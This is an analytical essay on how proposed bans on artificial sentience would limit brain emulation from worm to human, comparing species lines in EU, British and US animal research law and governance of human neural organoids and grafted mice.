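# Where rules against artificial sentience would stop brain emulation, from worm to human

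## Brain emulation, the planned order of species, and proposals to forbid artificial sentience

Whole brain emulation is the project of copying a nervous system into a computer model that behaves as the original does, through the same internal processes. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set it out as a research programme in a 2008 roadmap, when the idea was almost entirely theoretical. Neuroscientists have since built crude working models of the nervous systems of a millimetre-long worm and the fruit fly, and some plan to continue through larger brains to the human brain. Over the same period, some philosophers and campaigners have asked governments to forbid, or at least delay, artificial systems that can suffer. Such a ban would stop the sequence at some species, but which one depends on wording that the advocates have mostly left open.

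*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation, though many people use the terms interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

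Their example of a simulation, as opposed to an emulation, is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can produce convincing new entries in the author's style. But a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain, so if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none.

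The phrase "at some chosen level" is important because nobody yet knows which details a faithful copy requires. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum standard, a table of criteria ranging from the accuracy of the wiring to the chemistry that modulates it, but stress that a model could meet the standard and still be a poor likeness. They also reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. When they rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all ten. "Simulation" therefore also serves as the neutral word for any running brain model, including those whose builders call them emulations.

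### Three capabilities and an order of species

An emulation takes three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and running the resulting model, preferably in a virtual or robotic body.

Of the methods for recording neurons in a living animal, calcium imaging has the widest coverage. It uses fluorescent indicators that light up as neurons become active. Zanichelli and colleagues put its coverage at about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and around a million neurons, roughly 1% of the total, in the mouse. The method is slow and often misses the individual spikes by which neurons signal. No laboratory has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved.

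To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses that join them. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

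To run the model, researchers must choose equations for the neurons and then find values for the parameters in those equations. The equations range from simple ones, in which a neuron sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, to detailed descriptions of ion channels. The field is stuck on finding the parameter values, because a wiring map doesn't show how strongly a given synapse acts or how readily a given cell fires, and predicting these from structure alone (the structure-to-function problem) remains unsolved.

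The order of species follows largely from the difficulty of recording neural activity. Recording from every neuron in a mammal may remain impossible for physical reasons, whereas mapping dead tissue is limited only by cost. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules in small animals, using it to learn how structure determines function, and applying the result to mammalian brains for which only the wiring is available.

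The table gives round neuron counts, with the state of the connectomes as Zanichelli and colleagues described it in September 2025.

| Stage | Neurons | Connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete; around ten datasets, both sexes |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Several whole-brain scans; proofreading under way |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for the female brain and the male central nervous system |
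| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6 billion | No complete map |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex; 104 neurons fully proofread |

The steps are very uneven. The neuron count rises five-hundredfold from fly to mouse and more than a thousandfold from mouse to human. The fly, an insect, also has more neurons than the larval zebrafish, a vertebrate, so a rule based on neuron count and a rule based on species would rank these two in opposite orders.

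Zanichelli and colleagues list the macaque as a relevant species, but it is not among the five organisms they treat in detail. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys before it first attempts a human. Real plans may skip monkeys. According to *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint on digital suffering, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a fly emulation driving a simulated body in March 2026 and declared mouse and human as its next targets. This account is second-hand, and declaring a target is far from having the data to emulate it.

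### Sentience, and what a copy might inherit

For these proposals, sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is less demanding than intelligence or self-awareness, so a mouse that cannot reason about its future can still feel pain.

There is no agreed test for sentience in animals or machines. To make policy possible without one, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) suggests in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, a summary of his book, that decision-makers ask whether a system is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither" instead of whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate is a system for which the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience, one that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system. The evidence need not amount to proof, but a bare philosophical possibility is not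 enough. An investigation priority falls short of that standard, but there is a pressing need to find out more about it.

For emulations there is a more specific proposal, and an older one. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, called it the principle of analogy. The reasoning, pieced together from the paper and from what Sandberg told journalists about it, goes roughly like this:

1. An emulation has an internal causal structure "essentially the same as the original brain", in the wording that the publisher's release, *Can software suffer?*, took from Sandberg.
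2. If an emulated animal could suffer, people ought to avoid making it suffer when they can.
3. There will probably be no agreement on whether software can suffer, and there is no easy way to prove it.
4. Under that kind of uncertainty it is better to be safe than sorry.
5. So the working assumption should be that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system", and people should handle it with the care they owe the original.

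The second, third and fourth steps come from remarks made to Live Science for *Uploading the Mind*, and the wording of the fifth comes from BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*. The fourth step depends on an unstated comparison of what would be lost with and without caution. The caution Sandberg had in mind, using virtual painkillers or leaving pain signals out of the model, would sacrifice little, but much more would be lost by giving up a mouse model that might have spared live mice or led to a treatment.

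The assumption can also be rebutted. Sandberg would treat an emulation like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence", and Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* gives his examples of what such evidence might be. The simplest is a model whose internal electrical activity looks nothing like the real animal's. He thought a model in something like a permanent epileptic seizure would probably not be conscious either, though that case came closer to worrying him. Both tests require recordings from the living animal, which are scarcer for larger brains.

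The principle governs how people treat an emulation once it exists, but does not forbid making one. An emulated worm would have the same standing as a real worm, which in most laboratories is almost none. An emulated mouse would have the same standing as a real mouse, and people may experiment on mice under licence. An emulated human is the only one of the three for which the principle would forbid nearly everything a laboratory would want to do.

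The main objection is to the first step. Even if the model has the right causal structure, as a description of what the software computes, it does not follow that it feels anything. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a model of a brain in pain may likewise contain no pain. Critics disagree about what the model lacks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed the candidates in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Roger Penrose pointed to exotic quantum-gravitational effects in microtubules, structures inside neurons. John Searle appealed to the "biological causal powers" of brains, though an imagined critic in Aaronson's paper complains that Searle did not explain what those powers are.

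The usual reply is that simulating a mind may be more like simulating addition, which really does add numbers, than like simulating a storm, which doesn't produce a storm. Addition depends only on how a process is organised. If pain does too, a model with the right organisation has pain. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza make a related argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*: a difference in moral status requires some relevant difference, and some possible AI systems would not differ from human beings in any relevant respect. Someone who agrees with Searle will say that the missing biology is a relevant difference, so the argument mostly shifts the dispute to which differences are relevant. It does require critics to name the difference and explain why it matters.

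The distinction between emulation and simulation becomes morally important here. If behaviour alone were enough for a mind, both the diary model and the emulated brain would be candidates. Someone who thinks a mind depends on inner organisation has reason to worry about the emulation and much less about the diary model. Someone who thinks only living tissue can feel need not worry about either. The second view, a mainstream position in the philosophy of mind, is the one that sets emulations apart from other software. Nobody has an experiment that would decide among the three. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch's book and two others, describes a field that does not know what consciousness is, which entities have it or how to test for it.

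The objection seems too weak to justify rejecting the principle of analogy. The principle assumes only that an emulation *could* have the original's mental properties, and a critic has to be close to certain of a contested theory to deny that. The objection is stronger as a criticism of how little it takes to trigger the principle. "Could" includes very small probabilities, and Birch's demand for evidence looks like a more workable standard for a regulator.

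### The case for a ban, and the case against

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on synthetic phenomenology, his term for conscious experience in artificial systems. It would ban all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks the emergence of artificial consciousness". Part of his motive comes from an argument from 2003 that the first conscious machines would be defective and would experience their own defects. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes this argument at length.

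Metzinger's moratorium would apply to emulation mainly through the words "knowingly risks", since hardly anyone builds a fly model in order to make it conscious. Someone who accepts the principle of analogy knows that emulating a mouse risks creating consciousness, while someone who emulates a worm can argue that the risk is negligible. The wording gives no number and names no species, so the moratorium would stop the sequence wherever the authorities decided that researchers could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

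Later proposals differ in what they would stop. Bradley and Saad argue for delaying the creation of systems that merit moral consideration, explicitly including emulations, until the ethical problems of making them safe are resolved. They count a system as meriting moral consideration if, on the evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. This threshold is lower than Birch's, and one could perhaps argue that a fly emulation meets it. They also concede that not creating such systems may be unrealistic.

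In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that biologists can infer something about an animal's pain because its brain shares an ancestry with ours, and that language models provide no such basis for inference. This argument is weaker against emulations, because they copy the brain structures on which the inference relies. In the discussion under the essay, one person accepts this but fears that a slightly wrong copy could suffer without showing it.

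A commenter there also pointed out that pausing more advanced AI and pausing artificial minds are different policies. The second would cover emulation, but the first need not. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, governments have banned every system more advanced than a certain language model, and the emulation company operates legally because its emulations do not exceed that model on the relevant benchmarks.

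The general case for waiting is that a ban would be much easier to reverse than the creation of a population of suffering minds. Waiting seems to have some public appeal. In a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 69% of respondents said they would support a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI.

Opponents dispute both the value of a ban and its feasibility. One commenter on Elmore's essay argues as a classical utilitarian that more happy lives make a better world, and that a long moratorium would forgo such lives. The commenter adds that a moratorium would foster a fearful, restrictive culture that might well outlast it. Elmore takes the other side of an old disagreement in population ethics, answering that it is wrong to create a life of suffering but not wrong to fail to create a happy one.

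One practical objection to a ban is that only scrupulous developers would obey it, while others would continue the work. A second is that a laboratory that suspected it had made something sentient would have strong reason to hide it. Another commenter expects that within ten years anyone with a personal computer will be able to create a digital being of human ability, so enforcing a ban would require controlling every computer on earth.

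That last objection is much weaker against emulation than against artificial sentience in general. Emulating a brain requires a connectome, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would take about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goals of brain emulation, so a regulator could find most of them. This advantage would end once someone completed an emulation, because it would be a file that is easy to copy.

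A ban on emulation would also give up benefits that researchers hope for. Zanichelli and colleagues list an understanding of how memory and decisions arise from circuits, a quicker way to test psychiatric and neurological treatments, and perhaps AI whose architecture resembles our own and is easier to align with human values. Much of this depends on emulating mammal brains. A moratorium that halted work at the fly would therefore deprive medicine of far more than one that halted it at the monkey, and the loss can't be judged until advocates say where theirs would stop.

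### The law, and the kinds of line it could draw

No known law forbids creating sentient software. The bills of 2025 and 2026 do not appear to forbid it either, though with so many legislatures at work an obscure exception is possible. Legislators have instead addressed the legal status of AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood. In 2024, Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

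Such measures do close to the opposite of a moratorium, though people sometimes mention the two together. A bill that denies AI legal personhood doesn't restrict what a laboratory can build. A bill that declares AI non-sentient goes further, deciding by law what Birch treats as a question of evidence. If its definition of AI included emulations, the statute would be an obstacle for an inspector who wanted to protect an emulated mouse.

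A law that did limit emulation would need to draw a line, most obviously by species, scale or fidelity. A species line would depend on which animal the developers had copied, a scale line on the model's size in neurons, synapses or computing power, and a fidelity line on how faithful the copy was, whatever its species or size.

Each kind of line can be used for coverage or for prohibition. A coverage line marks the point from which a rule applies and a developer needs permission, and a prohibition line marks the point from which the authorities no longer give it. British law on animal experiments has a coverage line based on species. As *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes it, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence, and every application needs an assessment of costs and benefits, so work on a mouse is regulated but still goes ahead. Under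 Metzinger's moratorium the two lines would coincide, so the rule would forbid everything it covered. A legislature could instead require a licence from the larval zebrafish onward and refuse licences only from the monkey onward, which would leave emulations of the mouse to be decided case by case.

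## The species lines in animal research law

A legislature that wanted a species line for emulations could borrow one from animal research law. Governments decided decades ago which laboratory animals researchers may use freely and which require official permission, and inspectors have long experience applying those rules. *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), one of the fullest versions, sets the rules for animal research in every European Union member state.

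The directive covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). This includes vertebrate larvae once they can feed independently, and mammalian foetuses in the last third of their normal development. It also covers younger animals if researchers intend to let them live past that stage and the work is likely to make them suffer afterwards. It does not cover worms or insects at any age.

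Coverage also depends on what happens to the animal. The licensing rules apply to a "procedure", meaning any scientific or educational use that may cause the animal at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as a competently inserted needle. An experiment is still covered if the animal is anaesthetised, but killing an animal solely for its tissues is not a procedure.

Emulation researchers already encounter these definitions when they collect data. A team that opens a mouse's skull to record from its brain needs authorisation, and the directive's annex lists craniotomy as an example of moderately severe surgery. A team that only kills the mouse and slices its brain for a wiring map must follow the rules on humane killing but doesn't need project authorisation under the directive. Neither team needs permission for the model it then builds.

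### Authorisation and severity

A project can start only after a national authority has evaluated it favourably. The project must be scientifically or educationally justified, or required by law. Its purposes must justify the use of animals, and its design must be as humane as possible. The evaluation includes a harm-benefit analysis, in which the authority judges whether the expected results justify the suffering. The directive lists the considerations for this judgement but gives no formula.

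The authority normally has 40 working days to decide, and an authorisation lasts at most five years. Inspectors visit at least a third of laboratories each year, and those that use primates every year. After a project that uses primates or involves severe procedures, the authority must also assess what harm the animals suffered and whether the project met its objectives.

Every procedure gets one of four severity classes: non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe. In a non-recovery procedure, the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes. An ear biopsy is mild, surgery with proper pain relief is usually moderate, and inescapable electric shocks are severe. Evaluators assign the class by the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience after all precautions, and also consider its species, genotype, age and training.

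The directive bars researchers from causing severe pain or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, and from using great apes. A member state can provisionally lift either ban in exceptional circumstances, subject to review by the European Commission. Researchers may use monkeys, but only for a short list of purposes, including basic research and work on serious human diseases, and only if no other species would do.

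### Britain and the United States

Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* has almost the same coverage and uses the same needle threshold to define a regulated procedure. Its provisions on *Personal and project licences* repeat the three tests for a favourable evaluation. The establishment, the person and the project each need a licence, and unlicensed work is a crime, according to a High Court judgment published by the National Archives. NC3Rs (2026), the national centre for replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments, describes harm-benefit analysis as the heart of the Act.

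Officials can extend coverage more easily in Britain than in the European Union. British ministers can add any group of invertebrates to the Act by order. The EU's coverage list is in the body of the directive, and the Commission can change only certain annexes by itself. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records one use of that power since November 2018. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024) set new standards for housing zebrafish, cephalopods and some birds, and revised the permitted methods of killing, but did not change coverage. Member states must apply it from December 2026. Britain's amending regulations of 2026 are also technical, according to the minister's speech in Hansard's *Draft Animal (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026).

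American federal law has two overlapping regimes. The Animal Welfare Act covers warm-blooded animals such as dogs, monkeys, rabbits and hamsters, but excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research. It also excludes zebrafish, because fish are not warm-blooded. The Public Health Service (PHS) Policy covers all live vertebrates, including laboratory mice and zebrafish, but only in research that the service conducts or funds, much of it through the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The policy's statutory basis is the Health Research Extension Act of 1985, as NIH's *Notice of an Update to the OLAW Guidance Disclaimer* (2025) restates.

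A company that works on purpose-bred mice with private money can therefore fall outside both. Where the regimes apply, a committee at the institution reviews each project, but the government does not license each one as Britain's does. Neither regime sets a fixed upper limit on suffering like the European one.

### How legislators justified the lines

The directive covers cephalopods because, according to its preamble, there is scientific evidence that they can experience pain, suffering and distress. The preamble gives a similar reason for covering late foetuses. It makes no such argument for vertebrates as a class, which includes fish, because the European convention on which the older rules were based already covered them.

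The case for stricter rules on primates depends less on pain. The preamble mentions their genetic closeness to humans, their social skills, the difficulty of meeting their needs in a laboratory, and public concern. Only some of these reasons would apply to an emulation. An emulated monkey would have no genes, but a good copy might have a monkey's social needs.

Britain has changed which animals its research law protects more than once in response to evidence. According to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*, it extended protection to the common octopus in 1993, after officials considered the animal's nervous system and capacity for pain, and to all cephalopods in 2013. But *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* narrowed protection for foetuses by moving its start from halfway through gestation to two-thirds of the way through.

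The gap between the evidence and the law is clearest for decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters. A review led by Birch at the London School of Economics found strong evidence that they are sentient, and Parliament recognised them as such in 2022. The Animals in Science Committee, which advises the government, holds that all animals deemed sentient should have equivalent protection. But researchers can experiment on crabs without a licence. *Regulation of decapods*, a Home Office letter (Reynolds, March 2026), promises voluntary welfare standards first and treats inclusion in the Act as a possible later step.

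Cephalopods are in a similar position in the United States. In its 2026 spending legislation, Congress encouraged NIH to extend the PHS Policy to them. In September 2026, two senators complained in a letter that NIH had still not finalised even the guidance it proposed in 2023 (Office of Senator Booker, 2026). Cobb (2025) reported in *FASEB Updates Policy Statement on Use of Animals in Research and Education* that FASEB, a federation of American research societies, had extended its own principles to cephalopods.

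The evidence for sentience is more disputed in insects than in crabs, though some biologists think it is nearly as strong for adult flies. None of these regimes covers insects, so a rule that borrowed any of their species lists would not cover fly emulations until someone amended it, whatever the evidence showed.

The American exclusion of rats and mice never rested on doubts about whether they can suffer. Congress passed the original Act in 1966, largely because of reports that dealers were stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. The Department of Agriculture later settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start drafting rules for rats, mice and birds. Research institutions objected to the cost and paperwork, and in 2002 Congress wrote the present exclusion into the statute. The Act therefore protects a laboratory hamster but not a laboratory mouse, although nobody has a good biological reason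 to think that the hamster feels more.

### Copying the list or copying the regime

None of these laws, as written, applies to an emulation. The directive and the PHS Policy cover live animals. British law defines a vertebrate by its place in the animal kingdom and counts it as living until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. Software has no circulation and isn't an animal. The American Act extends to some dead animals, but not to computer files. British ministers can add invertebrates to their law, but they couldn't use that power to add software, because an invertebrate has to be an animal.

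If anything, current law favours emulation. The directive requires researchers to use an officially recognised method that doesn't involve live animals whenever one would give the result they want, and a validated emulation could become such a method.

Covering emulations would therefore require new legislation, and its drafters could borrow from animal law in two ways. They could take only the list of protected animals and ban emulating them, or they could adopt the whole regime, including its licences, harm-benefit test and exceptions. The table shows the results.

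| Original animal | European, British or PHS list turned into a ban | Animal Welfare Act list turned into a ban | European regime copied whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, fly | Allowed | Allowed | No licence needed |
| Larval zebrafish, once feeding independently | Forbidden | Allowed | Licence needed |
| Mouse bred for research | Forbidden | Allowed | Licence needed |
| Monkey | Forbidden | Forbidden | Licence needed, for limited purposes |
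| Great ape | Forbidden | Forbidden | Refused, with a narrow exception |
| Human | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |

If a ban covered the species on the European list, the sequence of emulations from worm to human would end at the larval zebrafish. If emulation were instead regulated the way Europe regulates animal research, the sequence could continue through the mouse and, under stricter conditions, the monkey. The American list would be a strange model for a ban because its mouse exclusion applies only to animals bred for research, so a laboratory could emulate a purpose-bred mouse but not a wild one of the same species.

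The bottom row follows from the texts, because animal research laws leave out humans, whom other laws protect as research subjects. A ban that copied the European list word for word would forbid emulating a macaque but permit emulating a person. Any serious draft would have to address human emulation separately.

The list is a poor basis for a ban. Its drafters were deciding which animals' suffering an authority should weigh, and they expected the authority to approve many projects. A mouse is on the list because its pain matters enough that researchers must justify causing it, but that doesn't mean no justification could be good enough.

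Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that animal experiments are permitted partly because they have a record of contributing to medicine, and no mammal emulation has such a record yet. A strict authority might find the benefits of an early mouse emulation too speculative to justify the risk. But the harm-benefit test already lets an authority refuse particular applications for that reason, whereas a ban would still block them after the evidence of benefit had improved.

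The bigger difficulty with copying the regime is that parts of it assume a body and a single life. Researchers must keep the number of animals to a minimum, but one emulation can run a thousand times, and it is unclear under the directive whether that would be one animal or a thousand. The ceiling on suffering would also work differently, because even if a faulty emulation might be in constant distress, its operators could pause it or restore an earlier state, and so could nearly always argue that the suffering need not last. A copied ceiling would need to be based on how long the emulation runs in distress.

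Other provisions translate surprisingly well to emulations. Anaesthesia doesn't exempt an experiment from needing a licence, so the virtual painkillers that Sandberg suggested would only lower an emulation's severity class. The directive rates prolonged isolation of social species, such as dogs and primates, as severe, and caging a sociable mouse alone for a short time as mild. An emulated mouse that spent months alone in a virtual box would presumably rate higher than mild, even if nobody did anything else to it.

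### Models that fit no species name

Any species line, however the drafters use it, is open to the objection that a brain model's species can be less clear than a laboratory animal's. A model may contain only part of a mouse's brain, combine measurements from many mice, or have features that no living mouse has.

Altered models are the easiest of these to handle. The directive already covers genetically altered animals, including some bred to have serious diseases. A mouse with a Huntington's mutation is still covered as a mouse, and evaluators consider the mutation when they decide how severe the procedure is. A regulator could treat an emulation with an altered pain system the same way.

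A model averaged over many mice isn't much of a problem either, because coverage depends on the species, not the individual. A model that mixes species is harder to classify. A mouse emulation built as Zanichelli and colleagues recommend could have a mouse's wiring but neurons whose behaviour the modellers inferred largely from fish. A statute could say that the wiring decides the species, which seems sensible, but no biological fact requires that choice.

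The objection is strongest for partial models. A rule that counted any model of mouse tissue as a mouse would cover a reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of cortex, which has fewer neurons than a whole fly. If only a complete brain counted, a developer could avoid the rule by leaving out a small region. The 90% threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues use for "whole brain" would give a definite answer, but they chose it to classify models, and a brain with 85% of its neurons might feel just as much.

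British law prevents a related evasion with living animals. Someone who removes or disconnects the higher parts of an animal's brain for an experiment cannot claim that the animal is now outside the Act, because the operation is itself a regulated procedure. But that rule depends on there being a whole animal at the start, and the builders of a partial emulation may never have had a complete emulation.

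A wrong species label also does less damage in a licensing system than in a ban. If a regulator mistakenly classes a small cortical model as a mouse, its builders have to apply for a licence, and the evaluators can consider what the model contains. Under a ban, the same mistake ends the project. This is a reason to use species names to decide which projects need a licence, and a finer test to decide which are prohibited. Animal law offers little help in judging parts of a brain, because a piece of tissue in a dish is no longer a live animal.

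## Rules on lab-grown neural tissue as a model for graded limits

A neural organoid is a small piece of tissue, grown from human stem cells, that organises itself into something like part of a developing brain. Laboratories usually make the stem cells by reprogramming skin cells. Researchers use organoids to study brain development and disease, and they can join several organoids, each resembling a different brain region, into a larger structure called an assembloid.

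The largest organoids are about the size of a peppercorn and have one or two million neurons, Lius writes in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*. That is roughly ten times as many as a fruit fly, but far fewer than a mouse. Organoids can't grow much bigger in a dish because they have no blood vessels, and oxygen diffuses only a few millimetres into tissue. But some have survived for nearly two years, and electrode recordings show their neurons firing in coordinated patterns, according to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026).

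Organoids raise a similar question to emulations about when a system that began with no claim to protection acquires one. An organoid isn't an animal, so the species lists in animal research law don't apply to it, and in a dish it has no behaviour to observe. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, told Lius that American institutions have separate kinds of committee for research on people and on animals, but none specifically for organoids. Anyone who wants to limit this research has to say which properties of the tissue matter, and the drafters of a rule on emulations would have to do the same for software.

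### What the guidelines require

The most detailed guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body whose rules are not law. ISSCR last revised its organoid rules in 2021, since its 2025 revision changed only the section on embryo models (ISSCR, 2025). ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sorts research into tiers, from work that needs no specialised review to work that nobody should do.

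| Work with human cells | What ISSCR asks for |
|---|---|
| Neural organoid in a dish, whatever its size or age | No specialised review |
| Organoid transplanted into the brain of an animal after birth | Review by an animal research committee with added expertise in stem cells or development |
| Human stem cells put into an animal embryo or foetus in the womb | Full specialised review; no apes as hosts |
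| Three-dimensional model of a human embryo | Full specialised review, with a time limit |
| Embryo model placed in a womb or grown to viability | Prohibited |

Transplanting a neural organoid triggers more review, but its size, maturity and organised activity do not. ISSCR's reason is that there is no biological evidence that organoids are conscious or feel pain. It adds that researchers should watch for ethical issues as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join more of them together. Nothing that neural tissue might feel would trigger a ban, because the prohibited activities all concern embryos and reproduction.

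The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who helped write the organoid guidance, described the group's attitude as "wait and see" in WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*. In December 2025 he told Hamilton (2025) that the field had moved rather quickly. The US National Academies concluded in a 2021 report that researchers must weigh the promise of organoid research against ethical concerns. The Day's *Stanford scientists grow human brain cells in rats* (2022) judged that existing oversight could handle the concerns raised by research at the time.

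Many of the field's leaders no longer think periodic reports are enough. Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025), in *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid research*, called for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field. More than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others then met in November 2025 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA fifty years earlier. The conference report criticizes existing oversight because local committees see only one proposal at a time, the ISSCR has made three substantial revisions to its guidelines in 18 years, and the National Academies may never return to the subject. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) also identified gaps in governance.

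Participants at Asilomar wanted someone to define which combinations of size, complexity and function should make ethical review mandatory, which ISSCR's rules do not do. They also suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that are evidently sentient, and tracking signs such as sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli and internal representations of the tissue's own state. They set no thresholds. *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* (Collins, 2026) reports that many thought "bright lines" or prohibitions could sacrifice treatments while the science was moving so fast. Sergiu Pașca, who pioneered the methods, helped organise the meeting, so some of this reluctance may reflect the interests of those a prohibition would stop.

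### Precaution before proof

The ISSCR bases its exemption on the absence of evidence for consciousness. Jonathan Birch calls for precautions on weaker evidence, as soon as a system is a sentience candidate.

Present-day organoids probably reach only Birch's lower category, the investigation priority, if that. The 2025 Asilomar Conference report describes them as unlikely to be conscious because they lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many researchers think consciousness in mammals requires. Unless transplanted, they also have no senses, muscles or internal environment to regulate. The report calls for systematic monitoring, which in effect treats them as an investigation priority, though it doesn't use Birch's term.

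The two approaches would diverge as organoids became more complex. A rule that applies only once there is biological evidence of consciousness might never apply, since the same report says science has no definitive marker or measure of it. Birch's standard can be met with weaker evidence, so it at least gives a regulator a basis for action.

One objection is that the standard is only as definite as the theories behind it. Some neuroscientists think feeling depends on the midbrain rather than the cortex, so they would worry more about a small organoid with working midbrain circuits than about a large cortical one. Neuroscientists who think the cortex is essential would have the opposite concern. Rules that treat both views as realistic would protect more tissue but interfere with more research.

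Comparisons with animals don't settle this. In 2019, a group called Green Neuroscience Laboratory argued that organoids might feel pain. The usual answer, as Greely relayed it to Lius, was that organoids are too small and too simple. Honeybees are a good reason to doubt the point about size, since they have fewer neurons than the largest organoids and scientists increasingly regard them as potentially sentient. The point about simplicity is stronger, because a bee's neurons form circuits that run a body and an organoid's do not.

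Greely thinks donor consent and the welfare of host animals deserve attention first. That seems right for now, since a mouse with a graft can certainly suffer and an organoid in a dish probably can't. But putting these issues first is no reason to leave the later thresholds undefined.

### Mice with a cortex grown from human cells

In September 2026, Pașca's group at Stanford reported in *Nature* that in living mice it had replaced most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, with human tissue. In earlier experiments, the host's cells had formed most of the connections before the human neurons could, because human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons. Quanta Magazine's *Lab-Grown Human Cells Form Working Circuits in Rat Brains* (2022) reports that when the group transplanted organoids into newborn rats in 2022, the human tissue came to cover about a third of one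 hemisphere.

This time the researchers engineered mice in which most of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, never formed, so that human organoids would face less competition from mouse brain tissue. They placed the organoids in the empty space shortly after birth. Starr (2026) reports in *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened* that within three months the grafts had filled the space, acquired blood vessels and become electrically active. Some of their nerve fibres reached the spinal cord.

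How human these brains were depends on the measure. Human tissue made up more than 90% of the cortex by volume. It made up about half of the whole brain, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un profesor român de la Stanford, în spatele unui experiment fără precedent*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's. WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the mice lost some 14 million mouse neurons and gained about 4 million human ones. As a mouse normally has about 70 million neurons, around 7% of the total would have been human. A rule that capped the human share at half would forbid the experiment if it measured cortical volume and allow it if it counted neurons across the whole brain.

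Even after six months, the graft also lacked the proper layers of a normal human cortex and was about as mature as the cortex of a human foetus halfway through pregnancy. "These are still mice," Pașca told Starr. Mice without a cortex moved well but did poorly on memory tasks. WYSO reports that the grafted mice did better on those tasks and interacted better with other mice, whereas Știrile ProTV describes only slight gains. Neither account describes abilities beyond those of an ordinary mouse.

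Because the hosts were already born, ISSCR's guidelines call only for review by an animal committee with extra expertise, as they would for a graft a hundredth of the size. The Stanford team went further and consulted an external ethics board. It also chose to end the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before they could form a connection that researchers who study human development consider a hallmark of consciousness.

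Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University and an unpaid member of the board, agreed with stopping there but asked, in comments to WYSO, whether an animal's potential to develop consciousness already gives it different interests or rights. She thought such mice probably deserve greater care than ordinary ones. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who did not take part, expects the ethical problems to grow if researchers move to pigs or monkeys, which live long enough for human neurons to form more meaningful circuits.

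The stopping point has another problem if it refers to the connection between the thalamus and cortex. In the 2022 rats, touching a whisker already made the human neurons fire, and signals from the whiskers normally reach the cortex through the thalamus. A milestone from human development may not occur in the same order, or mean the same thing, in a brain that is mostly mouse. Still, the team named its milestone in advance and tied it to what the tissue could do, which is more than ISSCR's rules required.

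### What happened to the 14-day limit

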